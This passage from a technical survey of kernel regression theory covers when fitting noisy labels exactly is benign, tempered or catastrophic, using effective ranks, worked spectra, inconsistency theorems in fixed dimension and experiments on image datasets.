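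The gain from invariance can be more than a constant factor. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) identifies two sources: a larger effective number of examples and, for some groups, a lower effective dimension. The lower dimension makes the error fall at a faster rate. Invariance is a disadvantage when the target violates the symmetry. For example, regression with a kernel that is invariant to half-turns makes the same prediction for a 6 and a 9 if one is the other turned upside down.

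### Error without a population null space

For an infinitely wide network with biases or a second hidden layer, and inputs uniform on a sphere, every target has zero null energy. This can also hold when the data are uneven. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) solved the two-layer kernel with bias for inputs on a circle whose density is constant within each of several arcs. The eigenmodes become waves whose local frequency is proportional to the square root of the density, but all the eigenvalues remain positive. A finite-width network's kernel has no more nonzero eigenvalues than the network has parameters, so it always has some population null space, though in a wide network this should matter little for smooth targets.

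If the target lies in the RKHS of such a kernel, the test error of an exact fit can therefore come only from the sample null space, label noise or a nonzero initial function.

The sample null space alone can cause almost as much error as a target component in the population null space would. Inputs with 784 coordinates have about 80.6 million independent cubic harmonics. By symmetry, a kernel that depends only on angles learns them all equally well on average, and the conservation law limits their total learnability to n, the number of training examples. With 60,000 examples drawn uniformly from the sphere, each cubic harmonic has a learnability of at most 0.00075, so the squared error of the average prediction is at least 99.8% of the harmonic's mean square. More data would reduce this error in a network with biases or a second hidden layer, but reducing it in a bias-free two-layer network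 would require changing the architecture.

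## Small positive eigenvalues: when noise can be fitted with little harm

Modes with very small positive eigenvalues, such as the cubic harmonics of high-dimensional inputs, are of little use for prediction, but they can make an exact fit to noisy labels nearly harmless. An exact fit reproduces the noise at every training input, and the harm depends on how much of that noise appears at new inputs. Many such modes can combine into a function that matches the noise at the training inputs and stays close to zero almost everywhere else. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) named this effect benign overfitting and worked out which eigenvalues produce it.

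### Where the noise goes

A mode in the population null space cannot help fit noise, because the prediction has no component along it. If a kernel has only ten positive eigenvalues, its predictions have ten adjustable coefficients, too few to match 100 noisy labels.

Now give the kernel M further modes with the same small positive eigenvalue. For a training input xⱼ, define

s(x) = (1/M) Σᵢ φᵢ(xⱼ)φᵢ(x),

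where the sum runs over these M modes. At xⱼ itself the function is about 1, since each φᵢ has a mean square of 1. At other inputs the M terms mostly cancel, and the mean square of s over all inputs is only about 1/M. So s is a spike at xⱼ, and adding one copy of it raises the prediction there by 1 at a cost of 1/M in test error. For n labels with noise of variance σ², the spikes add about σ²n/M in total. This estimate assumes that the spikes barely overlap, which requires M to be much larger than n.

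Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) describe the extreme case in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. They add a constant δ′ to any kernel k(x, x′) only when the two inputs are identical. This changes the Gram matrix to K + δ′I but leaves the similarities between a new input and the training inputs the same. The prediction at a new input is therefore k(x)ᵀ(K + δ′I)⁻¹y, exactly as in ridge regression with ridge δ′, yet the model fits every training label. It fits the noise only at the n training inputs, and a new input from a continuous distribution almost never coincides with one of them.

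### Two kernels with the same tail sum

How much harm the noise does depends on how many modes share it. Take n = 100 examples and a kernel with ten eigenvalues of 1, followed by a tail of M equal eigenvalues that add up to 1. Each tail eigenvalue is 1/M. Without a ridge, the equation for κ is

100 = 10/(1 + κ) + 1/(1/M + κ).

Solving it for a long tail and a short one gives the following values.

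| | M = 10,000 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue of each tail mode | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| κ | 0.0110 | 0.00111 |
| Learnability of each leading mode | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Learnability of each tail mode | 0.0090 | 0.900 |
| Σ Lᵢ² over the leading modes | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Σ Lᵢ² over the tail | 0.8 | 81.0 |
| E₀ = 100/(100 − Σ Lᵢ²) | 1.12 | 11.1 |

The ten leading modes take about 10 of the 100 units of learnability in both cases, which leaves about 90 for the tail. The sum of squared learnabilities in the tail is 90²/10,000, or about 0.8, if those 90 units are split evenly among 10,000 modes, and 90²/100, or 81, if they are split evenly among 100.

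If the labels are pure noise of variance 1, the long tail gives a test error of 1.12, of which 1 is unavoidable. The tail modes account for 0.009 of the remaining 0.12, close to the spike estimate of n/M = 0.01. The other 0.11 comes from noise in the ten leading coefficients. Ordinary least squares on those ten modes alone, which does not fit the labels exactly, has a test error of 100/90 = 1.11. Fitting every label exactly therefore adds less than 0.01 to the test error.

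With the short tail, the kernel has 110 modes for 100 labels, barely enough for an exact fit. The spikes overlap heavily, so cancelling one spike's effect at the other training inputs takes large coefficients. The tail modes now add 9.0 to the error. The leading modes add 1.1, ten times as much as before, because the errors in the tail act as extra noise in the estimates of the leading coefficients.

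Modes that each absorb little noise also capture little signal. Each mode in the long tail has a learnability of 0.009, so the model would learn almost none of the part of a target that lies there. If that part contains much of the target's energy, the predictions will be poor even though overfitting can do little additional harm.

### Effective ranks

Bartlett and colleagues studied minimum-norm linear regression with more input dimensions than examples. The eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix play the same role there as a kernel's eigenvalues. To describe the tail beyond the k largest eigenvalues, they define two effective ranks:

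rₖ = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)/λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)²/(Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²).

Both equal the number of tail modes if the tail eigenvalues are all the same, and are smaller if a few dominate. In the example, r₁₀ and R₁₀ are both 10,000 for the long tail and 100 for the short one.

Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant above 1. If k* is well below n, the theorem says that noise of variance σ² adds, up to constant factors,

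σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the test error. The k*/n term is the price of estimating k* coefficients from noisy data, and n/R_{k*} is the cost of the noise in the tail. For the long tail, k* is 10 for any b up to 100, and the expression gives 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, close to the 0.12 calculated above. For the short tail, rₖ never exceeds 100, so no k qualifies. The theorem then says that the added error is at least a fixed fraction of σ², however large n is.

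Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of spectra benign if three quantities vanish as n grows:

r₀/n → 0, k*/n → 0 and n/R_{k*} → 0.

The sum of the eigenvalues must be small compared with n times the largest one. Only a few modes may have eigenvalues that stand out, and the remaining modes must far outnumber the examples and have eigenvalues of similar size. The condition on r₀ preserves the signal, because the coefficients of the leading modes would shrink if the remaining eigenvalues had too large a sum.

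These demands conflict, because the tail has to decay slowly to spread noise thinly, yet its sum has to stay small. If the spectrum is fixed and infinite, hardly any decay rate satisfies both. Among eigenvalues of the form i^(−α) ln^(−β)(i + 1), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are benign. Many more spectra are benign if the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than n. Even exponentially decaying eigenvalues become benign if one adds a small constant to each of the first p, as long as p grows faster than n and the total added is small compared with n but not exponentially small. The long-tailed kernel above has this shape, with a few large eigenvalues and a flat tail.

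Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, connected the effective ranks to the learnability formula. They define the cost of overfitting as the test error of the exact fit divided by that of the best ridge, and show that the formula never puts it above E₀. The proof is short. Lowering the ridge lowers κ and raises every learnability, so the sum Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ² is smallest at zero ridge. No ridge can bring the test error below that smallest value, because the factor multiplying the sum is at least 1. The exact fit has an error of E₀ times that value. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, for any k below n with k + rₖ above n,

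E₀ ≤ 1/[(1 − k/n)(1 − n/(k + rₖ))].

With k = 10, this bound is 1.122 for the long tail and 12.2 for the short one, compared with actual values of 1.12 and 11.1.

The target does not appear in the bound, so the result also covers targets the kernel cannot express. A population-null component adds E₀a² to the test error, which is 1.12a² for the long-tailed kernel and 11.1a² for the short-tailed one. A long tail therefore removes most of the error caused by fitting that component as if it were noise.

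### A ridge built into the kernel

The training kernel of a wide network has such a tail when the inputs have many dimensions. Consider again a two-layer ReLU network without biases in which training changes only the hidden layer. Its kernel is u(π − arccos u)/2π, where u is the cosine of the angle between two inputs, and its expansion begins

u/4 + u²/2π + ….

For an input compared with itself, u = 1 and the kernel equals ½, with ¼ from the linear term and ¼ from the higher-degree terms. For two random inputs in 500 dimensions, u is typically about 0.045, so the linear term is about 0.011 and the higher-degree terms add only about 0.0003. In the Gram matrix, the higher-degree terms therefore add about ¼ to each diagonal entry and almost nothing elsewhere, as a ridge of ¼ would. Dividing the matrix by ¼ gives the kernel of linear regression plus a ridge of 1.

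Montanari and Zhong proved a general version in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2022), for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. Suppose n is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) for a whole number ℓ, and not too close to either. If the network also has sufficiently more parameters than examples, the test error of its linearised exact fit approaches that of ridge regression with a polynomial kernel of degree ℓ. The higher-degree part of the network's kernel determines the ridge, which they call "self-induced". Unlike the polynomial model, the network fits the training labels exactly, by adding spikes that have almost no effect on the average test error.

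They checked the case ℓ = 1 with 4,000 examples in 500 dimensions, a linear target of mean square 1 and noise of variance 0.25. As the number of hidden units varied from 10 to 1,000, the network kernel's error curve closely matched that of linear ridge regression with the predicted ridge.

In this experiment, a ReLU network's built-in ridge of 1 is larger than the best ridge for linear regression, which here equals the noise variance, 0.25. The learnability formula gives an error of about 0.043 with a ridge of 1 and 0.034 with the best ridge. The larger ridge slightly reduces the error due to noise, but it increases the total error by shrinking the linear coefficients too much. So the exact fit is not overfitting in the usual sense, and adding an explicit ridge would increase the error.

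### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues classify learning methods by their test error as n grows without limit while the data distribution stays fixed. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value. It is tempered if the error levels off above that value, and catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, in classification, rises to the level of random guessing.

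For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many positive eigenvalues, Zhou and colleagues showed that the class of overfitting depends on the ratio k/rₖ, which is the number of modes already counted divided by the effective number still available to fit noise. If this ratio tends to zero as k grows, then E₀ tends to 1 and overfitting is benign. If it tends to a positive number, overfitting is tempered, and if it grows without limit, overfitting is catastrophic.

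| Eigenvalues | k/rₖ for large k | Limit of E₀ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i ln² i) | about 1/ln k | 1 | benign |
| i^(−α), with α > 1 | α − 1 | α | tempered |
| e^(−i) | about 0.63k | infinite | catastrophic |

Mallinar and colleagues derived the limit α for power laws, so noise of variance σ² adds (α − 1)σ² to the lowest possible error. They know of no familiar kernel in a fixed dimension whose eigenvalues decay slowly enough to be benign without a ridge. Even for the benign spectrum in the table, convergence is very slow, since 1/ln k is still 0.07 when k is a million.

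The Laplacian kernel and the training kernels of ReLU networks on a sphere have power-law spectra with α = 1 + 1/d, where d is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. The added error is therefore σ²/d, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions and 1% in a hundred. Mallinar and colleagues trained Laplacian kernels on pure noise on spheres of several dimensions and found that the error fell roughly as 1/d. This result agrees with an earlier theorem that the Laplacian kernel cannot overfit benignly in a fixed dimension above one.

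The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall roughly as exp(−i^(2/d)), faster than any power, so its overfitting is catastrophic. In high dimensions, though, this may only become apparent with more data than anyone has. If we take that decay law literally, k/rₖ stays below 1 at least until k reaches (d/2)^(d/2), which is about 3,000 for d = 10 and 10 billion for d = 20. In the experiments, the error of ridgeless Gaussian kernels on low-dimensional spheres eventually rose with n, and the rise began at larger n in higher dimensions. On a sphere of dimension 1,000, it had not begun at a million examples. This helps explain why fitting noisy MNIST labels did so little harm to the Gaussian kernel machine of Belkin and colleagues.

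This classification relies on the learnability formula, which assumes independent Gaussian features. In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) proved the tempered and catastrophic cases for a wider class of independent features. Under their assumptions, the error for an exponential spectrum grows at least in proportion to n.

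When the features are dependent, as a real kernel's eigenmodes are, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix can be far smaller than expected from the spectrum, so noise can produce very large coefficients. Cheng and colleagues give this as a reason why the error of a one-hidden-layer network's kernel kept growing in their low-dimensional experiment, despite the kernel's power-law spectrum. But dependence does not always make the error grow. For the Laplacian kernel on one-dimensional inputs, the smallest eigenvalue also vanished, yet the test error stayed bounded. In low dimensions, the spectrum alone therefore does not determine the class of overfitting.

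### Deep networks trained on noisy labels

Mallinar and colleagues also tested networks outside the fixed-kernel regime. They trained a 28-layer residual network to tell 0s from 1s in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, after flipping between 0% and 50% of the training labels. Each network trained for 60 passes through the data, without weight decay or other regularisation. They measured the error on clean test labels for several training-set sizes and averaged it over three runs. For comparison, they also stopped training earlier, at a point chosen for each noise level and training-set size by cross-validation, which estimates the error on held-out training data.

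With early stopping, the test error fell towards zero as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels. With training to an exact fit, the error levelled off at a value that rose roughly linearly with the share of flipped labels. The slope was about one across the classification experiments, so flipping 20% of the labels led to an error of about 20%. This is no better than the nearest-neighbour rule, although on MNIST noise harmed that rule far more than it harmed the interpolating kernels.

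The same pattern appeared on other tasks. Residual networks that fit CIFAR10 exactly were tempered with ten classes and with two (animals and vehicles). A fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units could not fully learn a constant function on a sphere when a few labels were randomly flipped, even with 360,000 examples. These experiments cannot establish a limit at infinite n, and the datasets were moderate in size, but the curves showed no sign of approaching zero.

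A regression experiment tracked training and test error during a single run. The inputs lay on a sphere, and each label was 1 plus noise of variance 1. Both errors fell at first, until the test error was close to 1, the unavoidable error from the noise. Once the training error dropped below 1, the network could reduce it further only by fitting noise, and the test error began to rise. It levelled off at a finite value that barely depended on the number of examples.

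More recent experiments suggest that stopping early does not always help. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR10 pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars with random cat or dog labels. They measured the test error on 2,000 new pictures of cats and dogs as the networks memorised the cars. In models with fixed features and in small or shallow networks, the test error eventually rose. In larger and deeper convolutional and residual networks, the test error was lowest after the network had fitted all the random labels, so stopping earlier brought no visible gain. The result was qualitatively the same when the random labels were on pictures of cats and dogs, even though memorising these might disturb a network's other predictions more than memorising cars, which look different.

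Mallinar and colleagues test whether the error of an exact fit approaches the optimum as n grows, while Boncoraglio and Zdeborová test whether a network does worse at the end of training than at an earlier point, mostly at n = 7,000. A network could gain nothing from early stopping at that size and still be tempered. But if its early-stopped version kept improving with more data while its exact fit levelled off, early stopping would eventually give the lower error.

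Boncoraglio and Zdeborová use the built-in ridge to explain how an exact fit can be the best point of a training run. In their model, a share ε of the labels is random and the rest are the sign of a linear function, with n proportional to the input dimension. The Gram matrix is again a linear kernel plus a multiple of the identity, and b is the ratio of the identity's coefficient to the linear kernel's. Training to an exact fit gives the same predictions at new inputs as linear ridge regression with ridge b, and stopping earlier adds regularisation. If b is too small, early stopping helps. If b is too large, the error falls until the end of training but stays above what a kernel with a smaller b would reach. At the boundary between these cases, the exact fit has the lowest error that any kernel in the family reaches at any training time.

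Their formulas place the boundary at

b = (1 − c²)/c², with c² = (2/π)(1 − ε)²,

if the model starts from zero. Here c² is the share of the labels' variance that a linear function can explain, so this is the earlier rule that the best ridge equals the noise plus the null energy, in units of the signal. With 20% random labels, the best b is 1.45. The ReLU kernel above has b = 1, so early stopping would help it at that noise level. Exact fitting would be ideal for it with about 11% random labels. The model does not explain how a deep network, whose kernel changes during training, would come to have a suitable b.

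### Classification and other optimisers

Benign interpolation is possible in a fixed dimension for some methods other than kernel regression. One example is a classifier that takes a vote of all training labels, each weighted by 1/distance^β, so that a training point's own label always determines the prediction there. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) shows that this classifier overfits benignly in d dimensions if β = d. If β is larger, its overfitting is tempered, because the vote depends on a limited number of nearby points and a few flipped labels among them can change the result.

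Proofs for trained networks are scarcer. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all benign-overfitting results for networks require the input dimension to be well above the number of examples. Label noise makes the requirements stricter even for linear classifiers. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) found that adding a constant term to one can raise the dimension needed for benign overfitting, and that this effect is strongest when labels are noisy.

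*Deep lifts* (2026) bounds the error of networks drawn at random from those that fit the training labels. If a fixed share of the labels is corrupt, the bound levels off above zero as the training set grows. Up to logarithmic factors, that level is proportional to the share of corrupt labels and to the network's width. This is consistent with tempered overfitting but does not prove it, since the true error could be lower than the bound.

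The choice of optimiser also matters, because methods other than gradient descent can favour exact fits that minimise a different norm. In some settings, Adam selects the exact fit whose largest coefficient is as small as possible. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives conditions under which exact fits that minimise a given norm are benign in linear regression. Suppose the tail consists of M independent inputs of equal variance s², and the signal is confined to a few other inputs. For the ordinary norm, the conditions essentially require Ms² to be much smaller than n, and n to be much smaller than M. For the largest-coefficient norm, the first condition becomes M²s² much smaller than n. With n = 100 and M = 10,000, the total tail variance Ms² must then be far below 0.01 instead of far below 100. The long-tailed spectrum above, whose tail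 sums to 1, meets the ordinary condition but not the stricter one. The stricter condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that overfitting is harmful.

For the norm that sums the absolute values of the coefficients, whether overfitting is benign can depend on the distribution of the inputs. Earlier work had proved benign overfitting for Gaussian inputs, but Barzilai and Shamir proved that when inputs are +s or −s with equal probability, the added error can grow at least as fast as σ² log n. Replacing real features with Gaussian ones works well for ordinary kernel regression in high dimensions, but it would give the wrong answer here.

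## Results showing that kernel interpolation can generalise poorly

If labels are noisy and inputs have few dimensions, a kernel model that fits its training data exactly can still have a sizeable test error, however much data it is trained on. This happens even with kernels that can express every target, so an empty population null space does not guarantee good predictions.

The theorems concern consistency. The excess error of a prediction is its mean squared difference from the true function. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, call a method consistent if its excess error converges to zero in probability, meaning that the chance of a random training set of size n leaving the excess error above any fixed positive tolerance goes to zero as n grows. Kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel is consistent if the ridge shrinks at a suitable rate.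 The negative theorems show that consistency can fail when the ridge is missing or too small.

### How a noisy label spoils its neighbourhood

Among n random inputs in a d-dimensional region, the typical distance from an input to its nearest neighbour is of order n^(−1/d). If the fit passes through a noisy label and varies smoothly on that scale, it is wrong throughout a ball of volume of order 1/n around that input. As n grows, the balls shrink, but there are n of them, so the chance that a test point lands in one stays about the same.

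Take the Laplacian kernel exp(−|x − x′|/w) in one dimension, with inputs spaced evenly at a distance h. If the width w is much larger than h, the minimum-norm interpolant joins neighbouring labels by nearly straight lines. Suppose the true function is zero and the labels are noise of variance σ². At a fraction s of the way between two inputs, the mean squared error is then ((1 − s)² + s²)σ². Averaged over s, this is ⅔σ² at any such spacing. The learnability formula gives σ², so it correctly predicts that the error levels off, but at too high a value.

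A narrower kernel confines the noise to a smaller share of the line. However, its fit also sinks towards zero between the inputs and so misses part of the target. For a target that varies little from one input to the next, the two errors are:

| Spacing divided by width, h/w | Error from noise, as a multiple of σ² | Error from missing the target, as a share of its mean square |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
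| 1 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

If σ² and the target's mean square are both 1, the total error is lowest near h/w = 2.5, where it is 0.50. No width makes both errors vanish. More data helps only by changing h/w, which can already be set by choosing the width.

### Theorems for Laplacian and smoother kernels

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that interpolation with the Laplacian kernel generalises poorly in fixed odd dimensions. They assume that the inputs have a density on the unit ball that is bounded above and away from zero, that the true function is smooth, and that each label carries noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability. With a probability that approaches 1 as the number of training points grows, the excess error exceeds a positive constant for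 all kernel widths at once. Choosing the width from the data therefore cannot make the excess error converge to zero.

Their proof uses one argument for widths above about n^(−1/d) and another for widths below it, matching the two kinds of error in the table. They also require that the true function is not zero everywhere, because a very narrow kernel predicts almost zero at new inputs, which would be accurate if the true function were zero. Rakhlin and Zhai regarded the restriction to odd dimensions as technical.

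*Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions* (Buchholz, 2022) removed that restriction and covered more kernels. The theorem applies to kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space of smoothness s, which roughly means that the functions have s square-integrable derivatives. It assumes Gaussian noise and s between d/2 and 3d/4. The Laplacian kernel has s = (d + 1)/2, which is in this range in every dimension d above two.

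The proof does not cover very smooth kernels because some pairs of inputs are unusually close. The closest two of n random inputs are only about n^(−2/d) apart, so the fit must be very steep between them if their noisy labels differ. For s above d, such pairs dominate the norm of the fit, so the norm gives little information about how the fit behaves near ordinary inputs. Buchholz conjectured that interpolation with these kernels is also inconsistent.

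Later results support the conjecture. For kernels on a sphere that depend only on the angle between two inputs, Haas and colleagues proved that the expected excess error is at least cσ² at every n, for some positive constant c. The result covers every smoothness above d/2. The expected error is an average over training sets, so in principle a few very bad samples could account for the bound. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) proves inconsistency for a class of kernels that depend only on the difference x − x′. That proof also allows any choice of width, but it treats the inputs as fixed instead of random.

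An exact fit is not necessary for the failure. Within Buchholz's range of smoothness, Haas and colleagues consider any function with two properties:

- Its training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction.
- Its RKHS norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolant's.

With high probability, every such function has an excess error above a positive constant. The result therefore covers gradient descent that stops too late and ridge regression with too small a ridge. Haas and colleagues extend it to the training kernels of ReLU networks of any fixed depth, for inputs on part of a sphere.

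*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* shows that the problem is not peculiar to kernels. It measures smoothness by the average p-th power of derivatives up to order k, for any p from 1 upwards and k between d/p and 1.5d/p. Unless p is 2, no kernel produces this norm. Any exact fit whose norm is within a factor A of the smallest possible has an excess error of at least

C·A^(−pd/(kp − d)),

where C does not depend on n. The proof makes the neighbourhood argument precise. A fixed share of the training inputs have clearly wrong labels and no neighbour closer than about n^(−1/d). The limit on the norm prevents the fit from recovering quickly around most of them. With p = 2, k = 2 and d = 3, which corresponds to the Laplacian kernel in three dimensions, the bound falls as A^(−6). Doubling the permitted norm therefore lowers the guaranteed error 64-fold.

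None of these theorems gives a practical value for the constant, and Haas and colleagues note that their method does not easily show how the constant depends on d. For the Laplacian kernel, the learnability formula gives a lasting error of about σ²/d. If d is 10 and the noise variance is a tenth of the target's mean square, this error is 1% of the target's mean square. Such a tempered fit is inconsistent but accurate enough for many purposes.

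### A bound for wide networks

Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly*, proved a slightly weaker bound for a large class of kernels. They assume that the kernel's eigenvalues fall as i^(−β) for some β above 1, and that the noise variance is at least σ² at every input. The kernel must satisfy a mild continuity condition, and its eigenmodes must not concentrate too strongly at particular inputs. Then, for every ε above 0 and all sufficiently large n, the excess error averaged over the noise is at least

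cσ²n^(−ε)

with high probability.

The proof starts from the fact that adding a ridge can only reduce the error due to noise. The noise error of ridge regression is therefore a lower bound for that of the exact fit. Write the ridge as nτ, so that τ is on the same scale as the eigenvalues of the kernel operator. Ridge regression then estimates about τ^(−1/β) coefficients, the number of eigenvalues above τ, and noise adds an error of about σ²/n to each. The total is

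σ²τ^(−1/β)/n.

At τ = n^(−β) this would be a constant, which would prove inconsistency, but Li and colleagues could justify the approximation only for slightly larger values of τ. Setting τ = n^(−β(1−ε)) gives σ²n^(−ε).

The bound rules out an error that falls as any fixed power of n. With ε = 0.01, halving n^(−ε) takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many examples, or about 10³⁰. But Li and colleagues point out that the theorem does not prove inconsistency, because the sample size at which the bound takes effect depends on ε. An error that fell as 1/log n would satisfy the bound for every ε.

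Li and colleagues apply the bound to two-layer ReLU networks without biases, on inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. The networks start with zero output and train on squared error until they fit the labels. If n and the width are both large enough, the same lower bound holds for the trained network. They conclude that this contradicts the benign overfitting widely observed in neural networks, and that benign overfitting needs a different explanation.

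That conclusion is too broad. The bound is proportional to the noise variance, so it gives no information about networks that fit accurate labels. It also assumes a fixed input dimension and a fixed kernel. Some networks that fit noisy labels exactly did not overfit benignly, including the residual networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained on images of house numbers.

Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, proved the n^(−ε) bound without the continuity condition. Yang also measured the error by Σcᵢ²/λᵢ^q, where cᵢ is the error's coefficient on mode i and q is between 0 and 1. This measure is the ordinary mean squared error at q = 0, and it grows without limit for any q above 0 under the same condition on the eigenmodes.

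In the one-dimensional straight-line fits, noise in two neighbouring labels adds 2σ²/h² to the mean squared slope of the line between them, and this term grows as n². An exact fit can therefore predict values reasonably well while its estimates of the function's slope get worse with more data.

### Adding a narrow spike to the kernel

In the one-dimensional example, a single width had to suit both the target and the noise. Haas and colleagues give each its own width by using the kernel

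k(x, x′) + ρ exp(−‖x − x′‖/w),

where k is an ordinary smooth kernel and w is now the width of a narrow spike. They let w shrink slightly faster than n^(−2/d), the distance between the closest two inputs. The spike then works almost exactly like the constant that Mallinar and colleagues add when two inputs are identical. At new inputs, the exact fit predicts nearly the same values as ridge regression with the kernel k and ridge ρ.

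With a suitable choice of ρ for each n, the exact fit is consistent in any fixed dimension. For targets in a Sobolev space, it can converge at the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. The inconsistency theorems do not apply, because the spikes give the fit a far larger Sobolev norm than an exact fit needs. Low dimension therefore rules out benign overfitting only for fits about as smooth as those from ordinary kernels. For practical prediction, the method offers little advantage over ridge regression, since choosing ρ amounts to choosing a ridge.

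The same idea works in a small neural network. Haas and colleagues added a small, high-frequency wave to the ReLU, about 0.014 sin(100z + π/4), and trained a two-layer network with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points from a circle. Overfitting harmed the ordinary ReLU network's predictions, while the modified network soon fitted every point and still had a nearly optimal test error. Removing the wave from the trained network left a smooth estimate of the target. This is a proof of concept on a very simple task, and Haas and colleagues say it remains unclear how to design such activations for more complex networks and datasets.

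### When the dimension grows with the sample

In high dimensions, an ordinary kernel can produce such spikes by itself, because inputs rarely have close neighbours. A noisy label therefore disturbs the prediction at very few test points. With n inputs in d dimensions, the distance between neighbours scales roughly as n^(−1/d). For 60,000 inputs, this factor is 0.004 in two dimensions, 0.33 in ten and 0.99 in 784. Halving it takes 2^d times as many inputs.

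Liang and Rakhlin proved that exact kernel fits can generalise when the number of samples n is roughly proportional to the input dimension d and the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance decay favourably. The curvature of the kernel function then acts as built-in ridge regularisation, as it does for the ReLU kernel. Rakhlin and Zhai note that these guarantees extend to the Laplacian kernel, although they had proved that interpolation with this kernel is inconsistent when d is fixed.

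But in high dimension, the kernel can learn only simple functions. Li and colleagues cite proofs by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Mei and Montanari that kernel methods in d dimensions can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ from about d^ℓ examples. Learning therefore proceeds degree by degree, as the earlier mode counts suggest. For a kernel that depends only on angles in 100 dimensions, 20,000 examples are enough to learn the 5,049 quadratic modes, but each of the 171,600 cubic modes has a learnability of at most 0.12.

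The effective-rank estimate of Bartlett and colleagues indicates when noise does little harm. For n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), it puts the added error, up to constant factors, at

σ²(d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1)).

In the middle of the range, at n = d^(ℓ+½), both terms in the brackets are 1/√d, so the harm vanishes as d grows. Near either end, one of the terms is close to 1. This fits another theorem that Li and colleagues cite, which guarantees good generalisation only when n is a non-integer power of d.

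Even midway, the excess error vanishes only if the target has no component above degree ℓ.

### Image and text data

If d is the number of pixel values per image, common image datasets fall in the high-dimensional setting. n is about d^1.65 for MNIST and about d^1.35 for CIFAR10, which has 3,072 colour values per image. If all pixels varied independently and equally, a kernel could learn little more than a linear function on either dataset. But the kernel machines of Belkin and colleagues had test errors below 2% on MNIST, far lower than those of linear classifiers, so the effective dimension of the images must be much lower than the number of pixels.

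The dimension of handwritten digits does not seem low enough for fitted noise to do much harm. In the trials with random MNIST labels, fitting the noise exactly harmed the Laplacian machine far less than the nearest-neighbour rule. Handwritten digits thus seem to lie between the two settings, with enough structure for a kernel to learn nonlinear functions and enough dimensions to limit the harm from noise. Liang and Rakhlin's finding that a ridge penalty of zero was best for telling pairs of digits apart is weaker evidence, because those labels were largely accurate and an exact fit to data with little noise can do well in low dimensions too.

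The fixed-dimension theorems do not strictly cover images, because they assume that inputs fill a region of the input space. If images lie near a smooth D-dimensional surface, the neighbourhood argument should hold with D in place of d. One could estimate D by measuring how quickly nearest-neighbour distances shrink as the dataset grows.

It is harder to tell how these results apply to text, because its inputs are sequences of discrete symbols and their dimension depends on how a model represents them as vectors. In next-word prediction, the same context can also be followed by different words in the training data. No function of the context can then match every observed word, so theorems about exact fits do not directly apply.

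## How well the kernel formulas predict real data and trained networks

The learnability formula closely predicts the test error of kernel regression on standard image datasets, often even for very small training sets. It can be far off for trained networks, because training usually changes their kernel and often lowers their test error below that of kernel regression with the initial kernel.

How much a successful prediction proves depends on what the experimenters measured beforehand. For real data, they have to estimate the target's coefficients on the kernel's eigenmodes from labelled examples.

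### Learning curves from a labelled dataset

Canatar and colleagues treated each dataset as the full input distribution. They computed the kernel's eigenmodes on the dataset, used the labels to find the target's coefficients, and predicted the average test error at each training-set size. For the training kernel of a two-layer network, the predictions closely matched the test errors of kernel regression on two tasks, distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The match was equally good for a Gaussian kernel with a small ridge on MNIST and CIFAR10. That kernel's eigenvalues were similar on both datasets, but the leading modes accounted for very different shares of the two targets' mean square, so the targets needed different numbers of examples.

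With label noise of variance 0.5, the Gaussian kernel's test error rose to a peak and fell again as the training set grew, as the formula predicted. The peak came entirely from variation between training sets, while the error of the average prediction fell steadily.

The Gaussian-kernel experiments do not test how the formula treats the population null space. A Gaussian kernel's Gram matrix is invertible for any finite set of distinct images, so if the dataset counts as the whole input distribution, the kernel can express every labelling of it and the null energy is zero.

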